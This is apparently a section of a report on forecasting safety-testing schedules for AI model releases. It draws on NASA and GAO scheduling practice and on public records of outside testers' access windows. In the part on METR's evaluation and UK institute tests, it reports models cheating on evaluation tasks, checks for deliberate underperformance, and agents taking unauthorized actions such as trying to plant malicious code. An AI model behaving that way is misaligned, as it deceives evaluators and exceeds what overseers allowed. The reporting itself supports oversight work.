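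A lab can use the on-time probability in the same way. In the example, suppose managers can guarantee that a testing strand will never take more than ten days, perhaps by giving outside testers a higher usage limit. Doing this for one strand raises the probability from 75% to 79%, for two to 84%, and for all three to 90%. Each additional guarantee raises the probability by more than the last because one slow strand is enough to delay the report. Guaranteeing instead that repairs never take more than five days would raise the probability from 75% to 80%, slightly more than limiting one strand but less than limiting two.

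### When the release date can move

So far the release has had a fixed date. If the date may change, the forecaster can list the possible dates, estimate the chance of each and combine them:

P(*T* ≤ *D*) = sum over all dates *d* of P(*D* = *d*) × P(*T* ≤ *d*)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the lab releases on day 20 as planned, a 25% chance that a rival's launch moves the release to day 17, and a 15% chance that a shortage of servers delays it to day 24. The on-time probability is 0.60 × 75% + 0.25 × 34% + 0.15 × 95%, or about 68%. The average release date is still about day 20, but the probability is seven points below the 75% for a certain day-20 release, because moving the release three days earlier lowers the probability by 41 points, while moving it four days later raises it by only 20.

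The release candidate's arrival date may also be uncertain. If the candidate has a 30% chance of being three days late and the release date is fixed, the probability of finishing on time is 63%. If both dates are uncertain and unrelated, the probability falls to about 60%. A larger simulation can draw both dates at the start of each run, along with any rival's launch that would change the finish criteria. The same runs can also show how often the lab would finish the work due before first internal use.

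The formula assumes that the reasons for moving the release are unrelated to the safety work. This is often false, since a lab may postpone a release because the work is late. Suppose a lab plans to release on day 20. If the work is unfinished that day, the lab waits until day 24 half the time. The probability of finishing by the actual release date is then about 85%, even though the work goes no faster. A forecaster should therefore also report the probability of finishing by the original date, which is still 75%.

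### The Las Vegas hospital

In August and September 2009, auditors simulated the construction schedule for a medical center that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was building in Las Vegas. This is a rare example of a detailed schedule simulation with a published outcome. VA did not run this kind of analysis itself, and its officials said it was not typical in construction. GAO's *VA Construction* (2009) describes the auditors' method.

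The project executive first listed 22 risks. The auditors then interviewed 14 people who knew the project, including VA engineers, the builders and design consultants, and asked each of them four questions:

- How likely is this risk to occur?
- Which tasks would it affect?
- By what percentage would it lengthen them at the least, most likely and most?
- Which risks are missing from the list?

For example, an interviewee might give bad weather a 10% chance of affecting the project and estimate that it would stretch a ten-day steelwork job to 11, 15 or 20 days. In about 10% of the runs, the computer would lengthen that job by an amount drawn from this range. An AI lab could ask the same questions about the risk that engineers replace the release candidate after testing begins.

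The interviews added 11 risks. After merging some and dropping others for lack of data, the auditors had 20 items to simulate: 18 specific risks, such as inadequate design or a failed subcontractor, a general allowance for inaccurate durations, and a final check of the building's systems that the schedule had left out. The auditors linked the specific risks to 3,193 of the schedule's 6,098 tasks, with up to seven risks on a single task. Workers can recover from two problems at once, so multiplying the effects of several risks on one task would have exaggerated the delay. The auditors therefore scaled down the effects of risks that often coincided.

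The schedule had an official finish date of August 29, 2011. But it was already 21 working days behind, and the final check needed at least another month, so the auditors measured delays from October 20, 2011. After 3,000 runs, they got these results:

| Finish date | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|
| October 20, 2011 | Less than 1% |
| December 1, 2011 | 5% |
| March 1, 2012 | 50% |
| May 17, 2012 | 80% |
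| August 23, 2012 | 95% |

The auditors also removed the risks to see how much each added to the 80% date. Inadequate design added 59 days, changes in the hospital occupants' needs added 48, small change orders added 21, and late deliveries from suppliers added only six.

VA accepted the building on December 14, 2011, later than the official date, as the analysis had predicted, but earlier than in more than 90% of the simulated runs. One result cannot show that the forecast was badly made, since a good forecast will sometimes be this far off. GAO adds that the simulation estimated when the project would finish if managers took no further steps to reduce its risks, and recommends using such results to help manage a project rather than as forecasts. That is reasonable, but it makes the method hard to test, because anyone can credit an early finish to good management. A lab could address this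 by recording each step it takes after the forecast and rerunning the simulation with those steps included.

The ranking of risks was less useful than it looked, because the actual delays came from fabricating and erecting the steel and from changes to the equipment requirements. The analysis had estimated that inadequate steel design would add nine days and faulty fabrication eight, far less than the leading risks.

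How accurate the forecast looks also depends on what counts as finished. According to GAO's *VA Construction* (2013), builders completed most of the medical center in August 2012, and further phases were due in June 2014. Using August 2012 as the finish date puts the project near the late end of the forecast range. The later phases may include work that was not in the 2009 schedule. GAO and VA also disagreed about which original date to use. GAO counted a 74-month delay from the first estimate given to Congress, while VA argued for counting from the construction contract and put the delays on its four largest projects at no more than ten months.

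### The objection that the inputs are invented

A simulation can give an on-time probability as precise as the 75.36% calculated above even if all the durations were guesses. Critics can fairly object that such a figure makes guesses look like measurements. In 1963, Van Slyke called PERT's standard assumptions about the spread of durations "highly arbitrary" and acknowledged that good data was at least as hard to collect for Monte Carlo simulation, which also depends on the shape of each distribution. AI labs have particular difficulty collecting such data because they may be running a test for the first time on a model unlike any they have tested before.

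The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and checking how much the answer changes. Van Slyke suggested trying different distributions for the same reason. But changing one input at a time is not enough, because many can change at once, as GAO's *Chapter 12* points out. The next table changes two of the example's inputs together. It holds fixed the chance of an eight-day test relative to a ten-day test, and of a five-day repair relative to a ten-day repair.

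| Chance that each strand takes 14 days | On-time probability if 20% of releases need repairs | If 40% need repairs | If 60% need repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 82% | 73% |
| 20% | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| 30% | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Whether this range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If executives require at least a 90% chance of meeting the date before they announce it, they can decide without settling on a single estimate, because eight of the nine cases fall below 90%. If they would accept a 75% chance, the answer depends on the guesses, and the lab would do better to look up how often its past models needed repairs.

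Comparisons between plans can be more reliable than the probabilities themselves. In all nine cases, a three-day delay to the release candidate lowers the on-time probability by at least 30 percentage points. A manager can conclude that the candidate's date needs protecting without knowing whether the original probability is 55% or 91%. The forecaster should report the range along with the central estimate, rounded to "about 75%".

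Someone under pressure to approve a date can still choose favorable inputs, or test only a narrow range around them. Auditors using GAO's *Best Practice 8* checklist look for a list of the people interviewed and their expertise, the assumptions behind the analysis, and any evidence of bias in the data. They also check whether staff update the analysis as work progresses. An outsider who receives only the final percentage cannot check any of this.

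Sensitivity analysis also cannot show the effect of a task missing from the plan. The Las Vegas schedule left out the delivery of electrical equipment, the telecommunications work and the testing of systems across the whole building. The auditors warned that these gaps would make them underestimate the risk, and no change to the listed durations would have corrected that. An AI lab can find some of its own omissions by comparing the new plan with a record of what staff did before the last release, including unscheduled work.

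## Setting a buffer and acting when it runs out

A simulated schedule gives the chance of finishing by each possible date, but someone still has to choose the date. A lab that picks the earliest plausible one will usually either miss it or cut tests to meet it. Planners therefore add a buffer, which is time they leave unassigned to absorb delay. They have to decide how long to make it, where to put it and what the lab will do if it runs out.

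### Padding every task or sharing a buffer

The simplest approach is to pad every task. Suppose testing, repairs and the report follow one another. For each stage, the team gives a duration it has an even chance of meeting and a safer one it would rarely exceed. The difference is six days for testing, five for repairs and two for the report, so padding every stage adds 13 days. But all three stages will rarely run that late in the same release. If their delays are independent, one shared buffer gives similar protection with fewer days:

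√(6² + 5² + 2²) = √65 ≈ 8.1 days

The total is smaller because the variances of independent durations add up, while their standard deviations do not.

Critical chain, a scheduling method that Eliyahu Goldratt popularized in a 1997 business novel, is based on sharing padding across tasks. Planners remove the padding from individual tasks and put a smaller, shared buffer at the end. Goldratt's rule of thumb sets the buffer at half the padding removed, or 6.5 days here. This rule can give far too much time when there are many tasks. If 16 tasks each had two days of padding, it would give 16 days, while the square-root formula would give eight. *Analysis of resource buffer management in critical chain scheduling* warns that excessive buffers make the promised date later than necessary.

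The square-root formula gives too small a buffer when delays share a cause. *The effect of systemic errors on optimal project buffers* (2005) points out that models that treat tasks as independent lead to a "damaging conclusion", that long chains of tasks need almost no buffer relative to their length. For example, 100 five-day tasks, each with one day of padding, would get a ten-day buffer for a 500-day plan. If the planners had underestimated every task by 10%, no task would finish early to offset the late ones, and the project would run 50 days late.

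In the three-stage example, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of delays raises the buffer from 8.1 days to 10.8. A perfect correlation raises it to 13, at which point sharing one buffer across the stages saves no time. A lab should first use the record of past releases to correct its estimates, then size the buffer for the remaining uncertainty, some of which will still be common to all the tasks.

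### NASA's 70% rule

A planner who has a simulation can skip these formulas and choose a percentile, which is the date by which the work finishes in a given share of the runs. If the simulation includes merging paths, repairs and shared causes of delay, the percentile already allows for them.

NASA has used this approach for its larger space projects since 2009. Its joint cost and schedule confidence level is the probability that a project will meet both its budget and its date. A project with an 80% chance of meeting each could have a joint chance between 60% and 80%, depending on how often cost overruns and delays occur together. A lab could similarly calculate the probability of meeting its release date without exceeding the expert hours or computing power set aside for testing.

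According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), NASA normally gives a project's manager enough money for at least a 50% chance of success but budgets for 70%. Officials above the project hold the difference and can move it to another project. For the release worked out earlier, the 50% date is day 18 and the 70% date is day 19. An 80% target would move the date to day 23, because the extra time has to include another round of repairs.

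A 70% level isn't right for everyone. Bitten and Hunt (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting*, simulated sets of NASA missions under different policies. With a mixture of small and large missions, 76% exceeded the threshold for reporting an overrun to Congress when budgeted at NASA's historical level of about 20%, compared with 23% when budgeted at the 70% level. But when all the missions were the same size, a 55% level worked best overall. The policy also relies on projects sharing spare money, and the inspector general questioned whether the same levels suit a program with only one project. A lab with one major release at a time has the same problem, since it can't take spare days from another release.

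### Whether the rule worked

Of the first ten projects to launch after such an analysis, five went over budget, compared with 85% of projects in the decade before the policy. Three of those five overran by less than 10%. Of the rest, four came in under budget and one met its budget. The inspector general was cautious about this improvement because the sample was small, most of the projects were fairly simple, and the two largest had already received new, higher budgets before the comparison began.

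GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* reports that six major missions launched within both their cost and schedule commitments between 2009 and 2017. Each depended on three or fewer critical new technologies. At least two of them, Juno and the Gravity Recovery and Interior Laboratory, had no joint confidence analysis, according to *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019). The six missions may therefore have met their commitments partly because they were easy projects.

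Prince, who managed a NASA cost office, compared 13 missions that had the analysis with 25 that did not. Development took 29.1% longer than planned with the analysis and 27.7% longer without it. Overruns varied so much between missions that the policy could have reduced the average overrun by about 20 percentage points without the comparison detecting it.

Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth*, concluded instead that the policy had reduced overruns. The studies disagree partly because they measured overruns against different plans. Prince used the project teams' own estimates, made before NASA added its reserves. For 13 science missions, he found that costs grew an average of 20.4% from those estimates but only 4.5% from the commitments NASA made afterwards. The buffer seems to have made NASA's promises more reliable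 without improving the teams' estimates. A lab should record both the team's estimate and the announced date, since a long enough buffer can hide poor estimates.

### Choosing the percentile from the costs

Instead of borrowing NASA's 70%, a lab can compare the cost of being late with the cost of waiting. Let *L* be the cost of each day the work runs past the promised date, and *I* the cost of each idle day, when the work is finished but the model waits for its release. Promising a date one day later saves *L* if the work would have been late and wastes *I* if it would not. The extra day is worthwhile until the chance of finishing by the promised date reaches

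*L* / (*L* + *I*)

If a late day does nine times as much harm as an idle day, the lab should choose the 90th percentile, which is day 23 in the worked example. At day 22 the work has a 77% chance of being done, so adding another day would prevent an average of 2.1 units of harm (23% of 9) and cause 0.77, where one unit is the harm from an idle day. At day 23 the chance is 91%, and another day would cause slightly more harm than it prevented.

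| Cost of a late day compared with an idle day | Percentile | Release date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Day 18 |
| 3 times | 75% | Day 19 |
| 9 times | 90% | Day 23 |
| 19 times | 95% | Day 24 |

The result depends on whose costs the lab counts. A late release may mean contract penalties and a cancelled event, but the lab pays for these only if it waits for the safety work. If it would release the model anyway and drop the unfinished tests, late safety work costs it much less. If each missing day of work cost the lab only as much as an idle day, the rule would recommend day 18, even though the work has a 36% chance of being unfinished by then.

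The remaining harm falls on the people an undertested model might hurt. If each missing day of work does them harm equivalent to 14 idle days, the total ratio is 15 to 1 and the rule recommends day 24. Nobody can measure that 14 with much confidence, and the harm may not grow evenly with each missing day, since testers might have found the worst fault on the last one. The rule is therefore more useful for setting a date that the lab would actually postpone than for deciding how much testing the public needs, which the finish criteria must specify first.

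### Where to put the spare days

Suppose the lab moves the release from day 20 to day 23 and has three buffer days to place in the schedule. The release candidate has a 30% chance of arriving three days late. If the lab schedules all testing to start three days later, the testers will always have their full time, but the work has only a 75% chance of being finished by day 23. If the lab leaves the buffer at the end and testers can start whenever the candidate arrives, the chance is 86%. The chance is higher because any stage can use a buffer at the end, while days at the start are wasted if the candidate arrives on time.

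This comparison changes if outside testers can't start at short notice. If a group has booked its specialists for ten particular days and the candidate arrives three days late, the group loses three days of testing, even if the schedule has spare time at the end. In that case, the lab should put a buffer before outside testing.

A buffer before repairs makes sense if the engineers also have to be booked. In the example, testing never lasts more than 14 days, so the lab could schedule repairs to begin on day 15. If the candidate arrives on time, this lowers the chance of finishing by day 23 only from 91% to 90%. But it lowers the chance of finishing by day 20 from 75% to 60%, because the engineers can't start sooner when testing ends early.

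The buffer for repairs must also be long enough to cover a failed test. In *Managing Schedule Risk Expectations During Program Execution*, Malone (2023) simulated a 46-day plan for testing a piece of equipment. Varying only the task times moved the finish by about four days. Adding a 50% chance that the equipment would fail, with time to find the cause, repair it and test again, lengthened the plan by between 46% and 78%. Adding a possible redesign raised the increase to between 67% and 115%. A lab that sizes its buffer from the normal variation in testing times would have far too little time to recover from a failed test.

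Spare days just before the decision can absorb any earlier delay and give reviewers time to send a report back. Critical chain puts its main buffer at the end for that reason. It also uses "feeding buffers" where a side path joins the main one, as *Critical chain buffer sizing* describes. In a release, a feeding buffer might protect testing from a late sandbox or access agreement.

The cost rule also applies to these side paths. *Optimal feeding buffers for projects or batch supply chains* shows that the cost of adding to a feeding buffer should match the path's criticality, even if the tasks' delays are correlated. Preparation that costs little compared with a delay should therefore start well before anyone needs it. For example, if starting the access paperwork a day earlier costs $1,000 and each late day costs $50,000, the lab should start early enough that the paperwork makes the release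 late in only about 2% of simulated runs.

### When work expands to fill the time

Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time allowed, is a common objection to buffers. In Buehler and colleagues' deadline experiment, students given twice as much time took about twice as long. *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* adds that projects tend to pass on delays, but not early finishes, to later tasks. Critical chain scheduling is meant to prevent this by giving individual tasks tight durations but no deadlines.

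It is less clear how much time or money professionals waste in this way. Bitten and Hunt suggest that a project manager with more funds will tend to find a way to spend them, but they offer this as a reasonable assumption and give no data for it. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that one space probe launched in September 2025, three months before its committed date, with $22.2 million of its development money unspent. The project used a little over half of that money to cover higher operating costs and kept the rest as reserves. Work did not expand to fill the spare time, although this is only one mission.

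For a lab, it matters who uses the extra days. Bitten and Hunt give the example of a manager who spends spare money on "an additional test to ensure technical success", which may be just what a safety team needs. But if engineers use the buffer to keep improving the model before they freeze it, the testers get no extra time. The tight task durations in critical chain scheduling suit a red team only if the finish criteria already set its testing hours and the pass mark.

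A lab can answer the objection by guaranteeing outside testers a minimum access window instead of particular dates. The window might be ten working days, starting when they can use the frozen release candidate. If the candidate is three days late, the release also moves by three days, and the on-time probability in the worked example stays at 75% instead of falling to 34%. The engineers can still spend longer on training, but doing so delays the launch. A fixed wait, such as the 14 days that Anthropic plans to leave before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, needs no forecast, though it protects safety only if people use the time to test.

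### Tracking the buffer

The quickest check is to compare the share of the buffer used with the share of the planned work completed. If a lab has used six days of an eight-day buffer by the time it has done half the work, it will need a 12-day buffer at that rate. This check can understate the risk of delay near the end of testing. A team may have completed 90% of its planned tasks with most of the buffer left, then fail the last test and need two weeks of unplanned repairs.

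The lab should rerun the simulation every week, replacing estimates with what has happened so far. In the worked example, the 75% chance of meeting the day 20 deadline rises to 90% if all the testing is finished by the end of day 10 and falls to 60% if any strand is still running then. If testing then ends on day 14 and has found a failure that needs repair, the chance falls to zero.

These updates also test the forecast. A good forecast will rise in some weeks and fall in others, with no predictable direction. In the example, the two possible results on day 10 average out to 75%, the original figure. If a lab's forecasts drop by a few points every week in release after release, its initial forecasts were too optimistic, and the forecaster could have known it.

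NASA often skipped this step. GAO found that most of the agency's projects did not update their joint confidence level after approval unless they received new cost or schedule commitments. NASA policy did not require updates, and the agency said it relied on other tools. One exception was ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice. Krygiel's *Continuously Improving Parametric Modeling with Historical Data on the ICESat-2 Mission* describes how the team put past performance into later versions of the model to keep watching for a launch delay. Updating a forecast can warn of trouble but will not prevent it, and NASA still had to raise the project's development budget by 37%.

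### Agreeing what happens next

A warning is useful only if someone has to act on it. The lab can decide this before testing starts, when nobody yet knows which tests the model will fail. One possible set of rules, with invented thresholds, is:

| What happens | What the lab does |
|---|---|
| The on-time probability falls below 70% | The company stops announcing the date, and the safety lead can call in specialists from other projects |
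| The probability falls below 50% | Within two working days, executives choose a later date or a restricted release |
| A finish criterion is still unmet on the release date | The release waits, unless an authorized person signs a waiver |

With a restricted release, a lab can give some customers access on the planned date and continue the work before releasing to others. This release needs its own finish criteria, including a test that the restriction works. If the lab has not prepared for this option by the time the probability of finishing on time falls below 50%, preparing it may take as long as the original repair.

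A waiver should state the unmet criterion, the missing evidence, the reason for going ahead and the date by which staff will finish the work. As with changes to the finish criteria, someone who is not responsible for the release date should sign it. NASA's *Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level (JCL) Requirements Updates* (2019) similarly requires officials who budget a project below the 70% confidence level to justify that choice in the memo recording their decision.

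US law also requires NASA to report to two committees of Congress if a major project's development cost is likely to exceed its baseline by 15%, or a milestone is likely to slip by six months. If the cost overrun passes 30%, the project eventually needs new authorization from Congress to keep spending. An AI lab could similarly tell its board or an outside tester whenever a forecast crosses a threshold.

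Fixed thresholds give people a reason to manipulate the forecast. If any forecast below 50% requires an awkward meeting, a launch manager whose project is at 49% may press the forecaster to revise a few duration estimates. Reporting the range and every changed input makes this harder, but the lab also needs to keep the forecaster independent of the manager.

### Who owns the forecast and the date

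At NASA, project managers build the model, independent reviewers examine it, and a senior official outside the project sets the budget and schedule. But the inspector general found that several projects had started with an existing estimate and set the confidence level to match it, instead of working out the budget and schedule needed for 70% confidence. Reviews varied widely from project to project. Of nine projects the auditors examined in depth, five had significant weaknesses in their schedules, risk assessments or cost estimates. The auditors recommended software to log every change to the inputs, but NASA did not agree to add it.

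An honest forecast can also have no effect on the public date. SpaceNews reported that NASA saw a 70% chance of having a lunar lander ready by February 2028, while its public schedule called for the lander to carry astronauts in September 2026. NASA confirmed the forecast but said the mission remained on schedule. In 2026, it reorganized its missions and planned the first landing for early 2028. Officials had had access to the forecast for years, but no rule required them to reconcile it with the announced date.

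A lab could divide the responsibilities among three people. A forecaster who does not report to the launch manager would own the model and its inputs. The safety lead would control the buffer, so that nobody could take days from it to freeze the candidate later or launch earlier. An executive would own the release date and would have to explain in writing any date for which the forecast chance of finishing the safety work is below the agreed minimum. GAO's scheduling checklist includes a question for auditors about who controls and authorizes the use of spare time, and outside evaluators could ask a lab the same question. This separation would reduce the pressure on the forecaster but not remove it, because the forecaster would still work for the company.

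### Scoring the forecasts

The lab can learn whether its forecasts are any good by scoring them. The standard measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the work finished on time and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 75% forecast scores 0.0625 if the work is on time and 0.5625 if it is late. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who does worse than that over many releases adds nothing.

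The lab should score the forecast made at a fixed point, such as the day engineers freeze the release candidate, against the original date and finish criteria. Otherwise a forecaster could get a good score by waiting until the last week, or a manager could raise the score by cutting scope. The lab can score later forecasts separately.

Unfinished work can also distort the results. In GAO's 2026 review of NASA's 18 major projects in development, only four had finished, and three of those four were late. Across all 18, five were behind their original schedules. That rate of 28% seems to fit a policy under which about 30% should be late, but the 13 projects without a delay included four that NASA had paused, stopped or cancelled. A lab would distort its results in the same way if it counted a postponed or abandoned release as "not late yet".

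Even with clean records, a few releases are weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Suppose the true chance of finishing on time is 75% for every release, and one forecaster says 75% each time while another says 95%. After five releases, the overconfident forecaster has the better score if none was late, which happens 24% of the time. After 20 releases, the overconfident forecaster has the better score about 9% of the time and ties about 13% of the time.

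The formula for a simulation's margin of error also applies to real releases, which are far fewer than simulated runs. With 20 releases and a true on-time rate of 75%, the standard error is about ten percentage points, so the observed rate could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. Halving the standard error would take about 80 releases. A lab with a major release every two months needs more than three years to collect 20, and by then its models, staff and tests will all have changed.

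Forecasters can get more evidence by giving probabilities for individual tasks and for several dates. If each release has eight tasks, 20 releases provide 160 task forecasts. These forecasts are not independent, but they can reveal a consistent bias much sooner than release forecasts alone. If only 60% of the tasks that a team called 90% certain finished on time, the lab can lengthen its next buffer without waiting for 20 releases.

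## What public records show about testing time

People outside a lab rarely see the internal records needed to score its forecasts. However, some system cards and evaluators' reports include how long outside testers had access to a model before its release. These access periods cover only part of the safety work, since lab staff do most of it. But many come with dates, so outsiders can compare releases.

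### Documented access windows

Michael Chen collected many of these statements in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did the research; Chen spot-checked it, made corrections, and advises readers to check the original sources. The figures for three of the releases below come directly from the organizations involved: METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and a summary of Claude Opus 5.5 by METR (2026). The other figures come from passages Chen quotes. The last column converts each period to weekdays.

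| Release | Outside tester | Time stated | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release | 5 at most |
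| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

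The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's system card (15 days) and METR's report (three weeks). They agree if OpenAI meant working days. If it meant calendar days, METR had only 10 or 11 weekdays.

The median entry is six weekdays, less than a third of the 20 business days that the EU code gives as an example of enough time. Four of the releases predate the code. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes 20 business days as often necessary, but only for "substantially novel systems".

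METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. There were 20 weekdays from July 10 through August 6, but Chen notes that it is unclear whether METR kept its access throughout.

Most of these models had more than one outside tester, and the testers had different amounts of time, so it is misleading to give a single testing time for a model. For Opus 4.6, the UK institute had three working days, while its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5, with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

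The table has no rows for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Grok model, but groups outside the labs may still have tested them. The UK institute, for example, tested Astra. Google wrote that outside groups had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. It did not name its outside testers when it released Gemini 3, which limits what outsiders can do with those tests. The blogger Mowshowitz criticized the omission in his review of the model.

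### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how much of a window a tester can lose. METR puts the evaluation at two weeks and lists what happened in November 2025:

- **November 4:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **November 5:** It gained access to a version whose written reasoning it could read, and sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained and used the model.
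- **November 7:** A different checkpoint arrived.
- **November 10:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- **November 11:** METR learned that the November 7 checkpoint was the final one.
- **November 12:** METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations.
- **November 14:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR therefore had some version of the model for nine weekdays before its preliminary report, and the final checkpoint for six. It had three weekdays to repeat the work, counting the day of the bug notice. The published report uses results collected after that notice, except where it refers to an early checkpoint.

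METR could start again so late because it already had 170 tasks that an AI agent could attempt without supervision, but people still had to check the results. METR used another model to look for cheating in 385 of the runs, and it flagged 27. Staff reviewed those by hand and confirmed cheating in 14. The main result is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that the tested model completes half the time. Counting the 14 runs as failures lowered that estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of its range from ten hours to six.

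METR left some work incomplete. It wanted to know whether different agent software would improve the model's scores, but could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks. It searched 81 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and hopes to cover all of its main runs in future evaluations. It did not assess the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the lab, because a convincing assessment might require much closer collaboration with the developer.

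METR still concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which is a narrower claim than that the model is safe. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances. For example, OpenAI stated that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and knew of no evidence against METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements. Such information from a developer can shorten an evaluation considerably, but the result then depends on the developer's honesty and on what it knows about its own model.

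### What journalists have reported

The published windows mostly concern outside groups. Press reports also cover lab employees, though usually without naming them.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks so that the company could launch it in May. The newspaper, citing people familiar with the work, said the tests took one week. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. According to the system card, outside red-teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March, about two and a half months before the launch on May 13, and continued until late June. These accounts can both be true, because red-teamers can spend months on early versions while the tests that need a nearly final model get a week.

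The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the testing. One of them, who had tested GPT-4, said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

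The public record partly matches the Financial Times report. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. But METR had two or three weeks with o3, released the same month as the article, and longer with GPT-5 that summer. The article's eight sources make it likely that some testers had only days, but they do not show that all testers did, and several may have been describing the same few releases.

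Testers who also remained anonymous made similar complaints to Axios in July 2026. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that labs provide access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", which may explain why they don't complain in public. He thought this dependence led to both short testing windows and limited access.

Contracts can also restrict what testers publish. OpenAI had a legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI did not use its review to change any conclusions. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. An evaluator's published report may therefore be milder than its staff's private opinion. Anonymous remarks avoid that problem, but outsiders can't check them or tell how common the experiences they describe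 are.

A lab may release a model without a particular outside group testing it for reasons other than haste. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. METR had ten business days with the same model. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was reportedly the first major model kept from the institute before launch, that UK officials feared growing protectionism among US labs, and that Anthropic had given no explanation.

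A security concern may also explain why the institute did not test the next model before release, though nobody has confirmed this. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that weeks earlier the institute had reported 19 unauthorized actions by models during its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its controls.

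Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would miss another Anthropic model and might not get OpenAI's next one. The break ended for at least one model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, has a section on the institute's tests. Recording the missed releases as zero-day access windows in a forecast would make it look as if Anthropic had run out of time, when it may have had time and chosen not to share the model.

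### Late and missing reports

A report that appears after the launch seems to show that the safety work was late, but sometimes only the publication was late.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. The next month, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered questions about whether it had given the model to US or UK government evaluators. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the company had promised to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments. The card Google later published left out important safety results, according to Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance. He told Fortune the omission suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing and might still not have finished. He said another, more innocent possibility was that Google had done the tests but now withheld results until a model was available to all its users. Google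 was still calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview".

Bankston's explanations have opposite implications for estimating on-time probability, because Google missed the date under the first but may have met it with weeks to spare under the second. The card's publication date doesn't show which explanation is right. When Google later released Gemini 3, it published a card and safety results the same day.

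xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, about six weeks after the launch. In it the company identifies the model's biology abilities, which "significantly exceed human expert baselines", as its area of highest concern. It also describes the protections that it had in place "as of this writing". A reader therefore cannot tell from that description which protections were working when the first customers got access, and this matters more than the delay to the document.

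Anthropic published its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 five days after it released the model. Staff may have finished the analysis before launch and spent the five days editing, or they may still have been working on the analysis. Either way, outsiders had no chance to object before customers began using the model.

Sometimes a lab decides that it does not need new tests. OpenAI sells a "pro" setting of GPT-5 that does more computing in parallel for each question. It disclosed in the GPT-5 system card that it had not repeated the safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the existing results strong proxies. That judgement is open to dispute, since more computing can make a model more capable.

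Labs could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the date each test ended and the version tested. METR's list of dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max takes up less than a page and shows more about the schedule than a statement that testing lasted two weeks.

### Whether testing time is shrinking

The testing periods in these records measure different things, so the steep decline they seem to show may be misleading. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts seven months before it released GPT-4, but it did not say how long each expert had access. Its red-teamers had two and a half months with GPT-4o before launch, in a campaign that covered several versions. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5, but that was only one group's work on two checkpoints.

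It is fairer to compare testing windows from a single tester. METR's windows have grown since 2024, although none since GPT-5's has been as long. Its first four entries in the table average between six and eight weekdays, depending on how one counts o3, and its last four average 11.5.

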